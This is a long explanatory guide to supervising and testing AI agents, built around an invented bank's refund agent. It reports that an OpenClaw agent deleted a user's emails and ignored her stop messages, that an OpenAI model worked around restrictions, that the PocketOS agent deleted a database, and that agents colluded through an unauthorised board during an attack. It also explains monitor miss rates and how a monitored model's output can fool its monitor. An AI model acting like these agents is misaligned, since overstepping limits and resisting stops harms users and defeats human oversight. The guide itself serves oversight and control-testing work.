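- Edits inside the project folder also run freely, because programmers keep a record of changes to their code and can review them later.
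- Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decisions. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, where most hostile text would appear. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks a person to decide. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run instead.

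### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve too many requests. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Users approved about 93% of prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. To test whether people would catch a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the real command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The command could never run, but the testers didn't know that, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

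Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the commands it allowed, so adding a human reviewer with this level of attention to the classifier would have raised the total stopped to only 943, or 89.6%.

The testers may have been less careful than programmers at work, because they were not protecting their own projects. Anthropic also published the study to support a product decision it had already made. The decline during a session is better evidence of fatigue than the overall rate, although people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

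By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If approval prompts annoy users enough that they bypass them, a looser check that they leave on may protect them better.

People paid more attention to whole plans than to individual actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste, but it is easier to compare a plan with what one wanted than to judge a single command out of context. The bank should therefore ask its employees to approve each refund case as a whole, with the evidence in front of them.

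### What the automatic check misses

In Anthropic's tests, its classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's own staff, or about 40 calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

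The classifier first runs a quick check that flags anything suspicious, then a slower check that reviews only the flagged calls. The quick check alone would have missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more misses because programmers would not tolerate that many interruptions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be a step backwards for people who read every request. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

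Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the sessions. Tests by Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, give some indication of how well the classifier handles deliberate attacks. It missed 12% of Apollo's artificial attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

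### How experienced users supervise

People let Claude Code run without manual approval more often as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed all interactive use by people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

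Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to stepping in when needed, and argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

The Decoder, a technology news site, is less impressed and says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". A rising interruption rate also doesn't show that people are catching more dangerous actions, because users often interrupt for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%). Another 7% came from users who had received enough help and wanted to continue alone.

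There may also be little time to catch them. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a programmer who looks away for a minute can miss an entire turn. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

The agent can help by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This is useful when the model detects its own uncertainty, but it doesn't catch mistakes the model hasn't detected.

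### Choosing what to gate

| Approach | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Short tasks with a few important steps | Reviewers get tired and approve without reading |
| Approve only irreversible actions | Work that people can mostly undo | Software must recognise which actions are irreversible |
| Watch and interrupt | Long tasks in which mistakes build up slowly | Someone must notice in time and have a stop that works |

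The second approach can save a lot of time. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a person would need to review 80 out of 10,000 calls. Reviewing all 10,000 for 20 seconds each would take almost 56 hours, while reviewing the 80 for five minutes each would take less than seven.

These savings depend on the kind of work. Nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where programmers keep old versions of their files and can restore them. The bank can't undo the refund agent's payments and emails this way, so it chooses refunds for approval mainly by amount.

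Only watching an agent would be a poor choice for payments or deletions. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. But watching suits work such as drafting a long report, where a person can correct the agent halfway and lose little.

### When each step looks harmless

An approval gate usually checks one action at a time. Suppose a fraudster opens 20 accounts at the invented bank's rewards shop and claims a €45 refund with each. Every refund is below the €50 threshold, so no employee sees any of them, and the bank loses €900. Even if different employees reviewed the claims, each claim might look fine on its own.

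OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a similar problem in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes worked around restrictions to complete its task. Some steps looked acceptable individually, but a person would not have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI paused access to the model while it improved the model's training and safeguards.

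One of the new safeguards is a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. If the model seems to be getting around a user's instructions or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then examine what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

Users get far fewer questions this way than when they approve every step, and each question comes with a specific reason for concern. But after several false alarms, they may start pressing "continue" as automatically as they once pressed "approve". They also want the task finished, which makes them less impartial about whether to resume it. At the bank, someone whose performance does not depend on how many refunds the agent completes should decide whether to resume after a serious alert.

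OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

The replay is a sensible test, but its result is hard to interpret because OpenAI published no counts. Models behave somewhat differently each time, and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment perfectly, so if a replay ends without trouble, the model may not have tried the bad action again. A stronger test would repeat each session many times and calculate the detection rate only from runs in which the misbehaviour recurred, though it would still cover only failures OpenAI already knew about.

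### The OpenClaw inbox

Noticing a problem doesn't help if the person can't reach the agent. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", found this out in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through chat apps. Hers ran on a Mac mini.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, included the instruction "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails anyway.

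At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing, according to Willison's description of her screenshot. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, told it to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one meant to clear out old mail that was not on its list to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes there. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

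The account comes from Yue's own posts and screenshot. AIChief reports that TechCrunch, which covered the story, could not independently verify it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete her emails. Still, Yue, who called it a "rookie mistake", had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her professionally, so it is reasonable to believe that the agent deleted emails without permission and continued after she objected.

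The cause is less certain. Yue believes her large inbox triggered compaction, in which software shortens an agent's earlier conversation to make room for new material, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This fits with the agent having behaved properly on a much smaller inbox. But she also said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed one.

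Compaction also doesn't readily explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were new. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* suggests another reason. The software aborts the run if a message exactly matches a phrase on a list. By default, it passes any other message to the model at the next opportunity, while the run continues.

Yue had typed "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which were probably not yet on the list of stop phrases. The release notes for version 2026.2.24, apparently from the day after her post, list both as additions (OpenClaw, 2026). On her version, the model most likely received them as ordinary text, if it received them in time at all.

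### Why the stop should travel outside the conversation

Yue's messages were in-band stops, and she couldn't tell whether the model had missed, misunderstood or disregarded them. She then used an out-of-band stop, shutting down the processes on the Mac mini, which worked regardless of how the model had handled her messages.

Users type OpenClaw's stop phrases in the chat, and ordinary software carries them out. This is better than asking the model to stop, but a worried user has to type the right words. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list, so it would go to the model like any other message.

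The phrases may also leave some work running. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end any background processes it has started, which is another in-band request. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) reports that the "/stop" command had no effect during a compaction ordered by the user, a gap that has since been fixed. This may not be what happened to Yue, but it shows why developers should test that a stop works in every state the agent can be in.

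Her out-of-band stop also had a weakness, because she had to run to it. If she had been on a train, the agent could have continued for an hour. A stop button on her phone that cut off the agent's mailbox access would have been much better, provided it did not go through the chat.

Her original instruction, like the code freeze at Replit, was given only in words. If the email tool had required her approval before deleting anything, compaction could not have removed that requirement.

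### The refund agent's override path: approval

The invented bank can now design an override path for its refund agent, which handles about 100 refunds a day during the pilot. Suppose 15 of them need approval because they exceed €50, because the customer has already had a refund that month, or because several similar claims have arrived together. The last rule is meant to catch the fraudster with 20 accounts.

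The payment tool holds these refunds until an employee approves them in a separate case system. Each approval covers one order, one card and one amount. If the agent changes any of these, it needs a new approval.

Ordinary software takes the customer's email, the item, the price, the delivery date and any earlier refunds from the bank's records and shows them to the employee. It leaves out the agent's argument for paying, for the same reason that Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier. The employee can approve the refund, refuse it or take over the case.

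Some requests should not be open to approval. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending private data outside, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Similarly, nobody at the bank can approve a €4,000 refund through the agent. An employee who thinks the customer deserves it has to use the bank's normal payment process.

| Situation | Who responds | How soon | If nobody responds |
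|---|---|---|---|
| A refund needs approval | An employee on the refund desk | Two working hours | It goes to the team leader and stays unpaid |
| The monitor finds a suspicious pattern | The manager on call, day or night | 30 minutes | The related refunds stay on hold |
| An employee sees something wrong | That employee, by pressing pause | Immediately | The payment tool's caps still limit the loss |
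| A customer disputes a refusal | An employee who did not make the decision | Two working days | It goes to the team leader |

If nobody responds, the bank must not pay the refund or close the case. At night, the agent sends the customer a fixed message saying when a person will decide, then continues with other cases. This is less disruptive than ending the whole run, which is what Claude Code does when there is nobody to ask. It works because the refund cases don't depend on each other.

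The pause button works out-of-band, making the payment tool reject new refunds whatever the agent is doing. It is on every refund desk and on the manager's phone. The bank also applies the one-hour hold to all refunds, and the button freezes those still waiting. Anyone on the desk may press the button, but only the team leader or the manager on call can restart payments.

### Taking over a half-finished case

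Suppose an employee takes over the case of the broken kettle while the agent is still working on it. The handover has four steps:

1. The case system locks order 4417, so any further tool calls from the agent on that order fail.
2. Ordinary software checks the payment system, the order database and the email account, and lists what has already happened.
3. If the payment system has not confirmed whether it paid the refund, the employee waits for an answer before sending any money.
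4. The employee completes the remaining steps and closes the case.

If the list shows that the customer has received €40 but the order is still open, the employee only needs to mark the order as refunded and write to the customer. Without the lock, the agent could also send a reply, possibly with different information. The list also means the employee doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary, which would be unwise if they took over because the agent made a mistake.

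### Correcting a wrong refund

An employee can cancel a wrong refund at no cost during the one-hour hold. If the agent paid too little, the employee pays the difference. If it paid too much, the bank may have to ask the customer to return the money.

Asking may not be worthwhile for small amounts. Suppose each attempt takes half an hour of staff time, costing €20, and succeeds half the time. On average, the bank would break even chasing a €40 refund and gain €20 after staff costs chasing an €80 one. It could write off honest mistakes up to €40 and pursue larger ones. Suspected fraud should go to the fraud team whatever the amount, because someone who succeeds once will probably try again.

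The employee corrects the order record by adding a new entry, which keeps the original mistake visible. The bank should then search for other refunds with the same cause. If the agent misread a new sentence in the refund policy, it may have made the same mistake with fifty customers, including the one who complained.

### Approval at full volume

The approval desk is manageable during the pilot, when 15 requests a day take 45 minutes at three minutes each. If the same share of refunds needed approval at 8,640 refunds a day, the desk would receive 1,296 requests and need 65 hours of work to answer them. Eight full-time employees could just about handle that, but each would have to answer about 160 requests a day.

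Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50 prompts. They were judging commands during a coding task, so the number may not apply to refunds, but 160 requests a day per employee is still worrying. If the bank limited each employee to 40 a day, it would need 33 people, each spending two hours on approvals. It could also raise the €50 threshold and accept larger losses from refunds that nobody checks.

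The bank can test its own reviewers using Anthropic's method, by occasionally adding an obviously wrong request that cannot lead to a payment. One each working day would give about 20 results a month. If employees caught only ten, the bank would have good reason to reduce the number of requests before expanding the pilot.

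## The US federal incident practices: testing the controls before deployment

Planted requests would let the bank measure how well its reviewers work, but it also needs to test the payment tool's limits and the pause button, preferably before the agent handles any customer's money. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's networks, published advice on this kind of testing in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed-off environments in which developers test AI models.

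The title uses "super intelligence" (SI), the government's new term for AI, because a recent executive order requires it in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### The ten practices and their audience

The agencies sort the practices into five stages:

- Prepare: build technical controls (1) and get the organisation and its staff ready (2)
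- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity (3) and check that the monitors themselves work (4)
- Respond: collect and analyse evidence (5) and shut down unwanted activity (6)
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before agents resume (7)
- Report: coordinate with affected parties (8), notify the government (9) and inform the public (10)

All ten practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and their definitions to affect contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

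The main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". A bank that pays refunds for broken kettles is very different from these organisations, but it can use much of the advice on testing.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and so breaches the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable risk of it. The PocketOS deletion would probably count as an incident. If the refund agent decided by itself to offer €140 for a broken coffee machine and the payment tool blocked the payment, the bank could reasonably record a near-miss.

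The €4,000 email would not count, even if the bank paid, because the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed by the attacker. Excluding such actions may help a laboratory that studies why models misbehave unprompted, but the bank loses the same €4,000 whether or not an attacker gave the instruction, so it should record both kinds of event.

### What the agencies want organisations to test

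NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but to use AI attackers only where an attack that went too far could not harm critical systems. They also ask organisations to design controls assuming that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The bank should therefore not leave a known gap open in the hope that its agent never finds it.

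Organisations should also run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. They should assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, although National Law Review notes that one assessment can cover several runs. Work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A signature adds little if the leader has seen only a slide saying "testing complete", so whoever signs at the bank should see each pass mark, each result and a plain list of what failed.

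The agencies also recommend outside auditors. Johnson reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR, when they could hire established cybersecurity firms. The bank has an easier choice because most of its tests require someone who understands payment systems and access rights. An ordinary security firm can do this work, such as testing whether the system allows a €101 refund to the wrong card.

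Monitors need their own tests. The agencies suggest placing canaries, which are decoys that an agent could reach only by going outside its limits. The bank could create a fake order that belongs to no customer. If the agent opened it, the limit on order lookups would have failed. National Law Review adds that organisations should treat the output of a monitored model as a possible attack on the monitor. A hostile email might include a sentence telling the model that checks the refund agent's work that a manager has already approved the payment. The testers should send some emails like that.

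Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against this reliance on AI monitors. The refund agent's simple alert on any payment above €100 is a useful second monitor because nothing written in an email can stop it from going off.

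Before restarting agents after an incident, an organisation should confirm that its monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. The bank could run the same checks before the first launch, except for the replay, since there is no incident yet.

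### Deployers and outside victims

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices do little for the organisations that agents have harmed. Between July and October, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation, and about half reached an outside party. The co-founder's own count is above 80. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so they are not part of the document's main audience.

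The agencies tell developers to notify affected organisations, but a notice can come late. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another. The TechRadar article points out that companies often keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence may be nearly or already gone when a notice arrives. Keeping sign-in and payment logs for six months would have covered both delays.

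The author also objects that the monitoring practice names four layers (the model, the harness, the machine and the network) but leaves out identity systems, which handle the sign-ins, tokens and permissions a deployed agent uses to act. If someone copied the refund agent's token and used it from another computer in the bank, all four layers around the agent would look normal, but the identity system would show one login in use in two places.

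Mitiga has an interest in selling security work to deployers, but the omission is real. It is narrower than the article's title might suggest, because the agencies also ask organisations to limit agents' access and revoke credentials after an incident. NIST has heard a similar concern from others. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May workshop wanted stronger management of agents' accounts and permissions, and warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent connected to several services.

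CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published separate guidance for deployers on 1 May. The NSA encourages organisations that use agentic AI services to adopt the guidance's recommendations. TinyFish, an AI company, quotes the agencies' advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This advice is sensible for the refund agent, but the bank still has to write its own tests.

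### Testing a forecast and testing a control

The bank's validators test the scoring model on held-out loans, whose outcomes they already know, and decide whether its error rate is low enough, since every credit model is wrong about some borrowers.

Employees could test part of the refund agent's work in a similar way, by agreeing on the right outcome for 500 old complaints and measuring how often the agent reaches it. But an agent that handles 99% of them correctly might still be impossible to stop, and this test wouldn't reveal that.

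To test an agent's controls, the bank has to attempt forbidden actions, break the controls to see what happens without them, and order a stop while the agent is busy. The controls must also meet a stricter standard than a predictive model. A lender can allow for a 5% default rate when it sets interest rates, but a payment tool that lets through 5% of refunds above its limit is broken.

### The refund agent's test plan

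The table gives the invented bank's plan for its refund agent. All the figures are invented, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

| Control | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tool scope | Attempt every forbidden call with the agent's own credential, mixed with permitted calls | The receiving system's log shows that it refused every forbidden call and accepted every permitted one |
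| Resistance to hostile emails | Send 300 varied hostile emails | No wrongful refund or disclosure; the bank investigates every attempt that a tool had to block |
| Behaviour when a control fails | Switch off the spending counter, the approval system and the monitor, one at a time | No refund goes out during the fault, and the manager on call gets an alert within a minute |
| Kill switch | Hold 20 stand-down drills with five agents | No service accepts a new action more than five seconds after the order; all tokens fail within a minute; no queued work goes out in the next 24 hours |
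| Approval | Mix 20 bad requests with 380 good ones | Reviewers catch at least 18 bad requests, refuse at most 19 good ones and answer 95% within two working hours |
| Takeover | Take over 20 half-finished cases | The agent can do nothing more on those orders, and the list of completed steps matches the records |

The testers should first check that their test environment is separate from the live one. In Anthropic's incidents, according to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The bank can check by sending one small refund to the live payment system with the test credential, and should delay the tests if the payment goes through.

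### Trying every forbidden action

Testers should write the forbidden tool calls themselves and send them with the agent's credential, as if the model had already gone wrong. If they only ask the agent to make a forbidden refund, the model may decline, and the test won't show whether the payment tool would have blocked it.

Most mistakes in limits occur at or just past the threshold. The testers should request a refund of €50.01 without approval, €100.01 with approval, and €0.01 once the hourly total has reached €1,000. They should also try to use an €80 approval for a €90 refund, send a reply to an address that is not on the order, and open another customer's record. Sending two refunds at the same instant can show whether the daily cap counts both.

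The tests include permitted calls as well as forbidden ones because a refusal alone does not show that a limit works. If the test credential had expired, every service would refuse every call and the limits would appear to work. When a €50 refund goes through and a €50.01 refund does not, the testers know that the €50 limit caused the refusal.

The evidence has to come from the system that received the call. The agent might report that a refund failed because the connection timed out, even though the payment system had already accepted the refund. The testers should read the payment log and then check that the balance of the test account has not changed.

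Testers should also try actions that are not on the list, such as creating a second login or editing the agent's own permissions. Knight Capital never looked for gaps of this kind when it reviewed its controls.

Next, the testers disable parts of the system. With the spending counter off, the payment tool cannot check how much the agent has already paid, so it should refuse all refunds. It is just as important that the counter keeps its total when it restarts, because otherwise anyone who can crash it can give the agent another €5,000 to spend. The testers also need to disable the monitor and tamper with it, since the federal practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, as The Vanguard USA reports.

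### The stand-down drill

A stand-down drill tests whether agents that have been told to stop have no remaining access and are doing nothing. The Homeland Security Newswire article *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should give agents no access to their systems until they are sure of this. It also argues that the drill must include agents working as a team, because of the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this coordination.

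The bank expects to run several copies of the refund agent at full volume, so its drill uses five:

1. The testers give the five agents 1,000 invented cases, each with a refund of €1 in test money.
2. They let work build up until some refunds are in the one-hour hold, some emails are queued and at least one tool call is waiting for an answer.
3. Someone who might really be on duty presses the pause button, at a time the refund desk does not know in advance.
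4. The testers find the last action that each service accepted. The time between the order and that action is the stop delay.
5. They try each agent's tokens on every service.
6. They keep watching for 24 hours, in case a held refund goes out, a program restarts or an overnight job picks up unfinished work.

The drill uses €1 refunds to avoid reaching the hourly cap. Five agents working at full speed would together pay a refund every two seconds, so at €40 each they would reach the €1,000 cap in 50 seconds. Payments would then stop whether or not anyone had pressed the button, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the kill switch had worked.

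One drill is also too few. Suppose the payment tool checked only every 30 seconds whether the button had been pressed. With lucky timing, a single drill could show a delay of four seconds. Over twenty drills, the average would be about 15 seconds and the longest probably close to 29. The bank should judge the button by the longest delay, since it cannot choose when an emergency happens.

In half of the drills, the monitor should give the order instead of a person. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

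In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a similar drill for internet providers. An employee withdraws an agent's permission halfway through a set of harmless changes, and someone then checks independently that its queued actions and delegated tasks have stopped and its credentials no longer work. Tsipursky says a green dashboard indicator is "insufficient evidence" of this.

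Testing the refund agent's email account and payment credential on separate days could miss problems in how they work together. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* quotes Matthew Rogers of CISA warning operators of critical infrastructure against relying on "short, isolated little tests". He was talking about isolating vital equipment during a cyberattack, but the same problem could affect the refund agent. Each service might stop correctly when tested alone, while an email already in the queue could still promise a refund that the payment system had just frozen.

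The drill should also show that the bank's fraud assistant and call-centre software keep running when the button stops the five agents. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to.

If the Kiteworks survey is even roughly right, most organisations have never held such a drill.

### Testing the reviewers

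Before launch, the bank can measure its reviewers' speed and rejection rates, as IMDA recommends. It can test them on copies of old cases mixed with requests the testers know are bad. For example, one might come from a customer who had already received a refund, and another might match a group of nearly identical claims from new accounts.

The test also needs plenty of good requests. Reviewers who refused everything would catch all 20 bad ones but also deny 380 honest customers their money. Some of the bad requests should come late in the day, because Anthropic's testers were much worse at noticing dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

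Twenty planted requests are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. A team that catches only 72% of bad requests on average would still catch 18 or more of the 20 in about 5% of tests. People also tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the result probably overstates how well the reviewers normally do. The planted requests should therefore continue after launch, when they can be sent without warning.

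Reviewers who answer every request in five seconds easily meet the two-hour target but have probably read very little, so the bank should check the fastest answers as well as the slowest. It should also deliberately leave some refund requests unanswered to confirm that they reach the team leader and stay unpaid.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Even a thorough test uses invented cases, and real customers will do things the testers did not imagine, so the bank gives the agent its powers gradually.

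| Stage | What the agent does | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Works on copies of real cases, with a dummy payment system | After 2,000 cases, once employees have explained every serious disagreement |
| Read-only | Looks up live orders and suggests an answer; employees pay and reply | After two weeks with no lookup outside the customer's own orders |
| Capped | Pays up to 100 refunds a day, within the €5,000 daily cap | After 30 days without a serious failure, and a successful drill on the live system |
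| Full | Pays up to 8,640 refunds a day, after increases in several steps | It stays here while it keeps passing its tests |

In shadow running, employees handle the real cases and the bank compares their decisions with the agent's. Someone has to review each disagreement, because the employee may be wrong. This stage reveals little about fraud, because an attacker who gets no money from the agent has no reason to improve the attack.

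The read-only stage is the first to use live data. The agent still cannot make payments, but a mistake could now expose someone's address, so the limits on lookups must already work. The agent first gets a live payment credential in the capped stage. A drill in the test environment cannot show that this credential will stop working when it should, so the bank repeats the drill on the live system with a few test accounts and a few euros.

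*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* recommends increasing an agent's autonomy only with a documented track record, explicit limits, a business reason and the approval of a named person. Each increase should expire unless that person renews it. The guide also suggests setting a threshold for reconsidering the agent's autonomy, such as people undoing two of its actions in a quarter. A fixed count works for an agent that rarely acts, but the refund agent would make almost 780,000 refunds a quarter at full volume. The bank should therefore set a rate instead, with a much lower limit for serious mistakes.

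### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent passes all 300 of its hostile-email trials. The bank can work out how high the real failure rate might still be.

If the agent fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual method is to find the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

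(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate just below 1%. An attacker who sent 300 emails to an agent with a 1% failure rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

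The bank needs 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 0.1%, and 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01%. A single failure in 300 trials raises it from 1% to about 1.6%. If the testers then fix the fault, they should restart the count rather than repeat only the email that caused it, because the fix has changed the system.

The same arithmetic applies to the capped stage, where thirty days at 100 refunds a day gives 3,000 refunds. If all of them were correct, the upper bound would be 0.1%, which at full volume could mean almost nine wrong refunds a day. But a wrongful €40 refund looks normal in the payment log, so the bank can count only the refunds that an employee has carefully rechecked. If employees recheck one in ten and find no errors, the sample is 300 and the bound returns to 1%. At full volume, that could be about 86 wrong refunds a day, costing roughly €3,500.

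To be reasonably sure of fewer than one wrong refund a day at full volume, the bank would have to recheck about 26,000 refunds without finding a mistake. At 100 a day, this would take more than eight months. Expanding in steps is more practical, with caps that keep losses tolerable if the true error rate is near the upper bound.

Repeated trials matter less for a fixed rule in ordinary software. If the payment tool refuses €100.01 once, it will almost certainly refuse it the next 299 times, so testers learn more from trying different cards, currencies and timings. The bank needs many trials mainly for the parts whose behaviour varies, such as the model, the monitor and the people.

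### Why the bound is usually too optimistic

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the agent will meet later. The bank's 300 emails may satisfy neither condition. If a tester writes ten emails and a language model rewords each one thirty times, the test may contain only ten distinct ideas. With ten independent trials, the exact upper bound is about 26%.

Attackers are also not limited to the testers' emails. They keep what works and change what fails, so even 300 independent trials would give a bound only for the testers' attacks, not for the next fraudster's. The test environment may also differ from the real one in some small way, such as having shorter customer histories. Summer Yue's agent, for example, behaved well for weeks on a small inbox.

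A new version of the language model is a larger problem, because the earlier 300 trials tested a system that the bank no longer runs. The new version may well be better, but the bank cannot add the old trials to the new ones to get a lower bound. A new tool causes a similar problem, because it lets the agent do things that were impossible during the tests.

Test results for the tool limits are more likely than the other results to remain valid after a model update. The payment tool rejects a payment of €100.01 whichever model requests it, so the bank does not need to repeat those tests unless something else has changed. This is a practical reason to put as many limits as possible in the tools.

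The bank can match each retest to the change:

- A new model version, or an edit to the refund policy in the prompt: repeat the hostile emails and the old complaints, and count from zero.
- A new tool or a higher limit: repeat the forbidden calls, test the new combinations of tools and hold another drill.
- A change to the credentials, the payment system or the pause button: repeat the forbidden calls and the drill.
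- More requests per reviewer, or new staff on the refund desk: repeat the reviewers' test.
- An incident or a near-miss: replay it several times and run the restart checks.
- Three months without any of these: hold a drill anyway. EU trading firms must test their shutdown arrangements only once a year, but the refund desk's staff change more often than that.

The first item depends on knowing that the model has changed. The bank should ask its supplier to announce updates in advance and, where possible, to let the bank stay on one version until the tests are complete. The bank can also run the same 50 test emails every night and compare the agent's answers with earlier ones. The answers will vary a little, but a sudden shift would be a reason to call the supplier before the refund desk opens.
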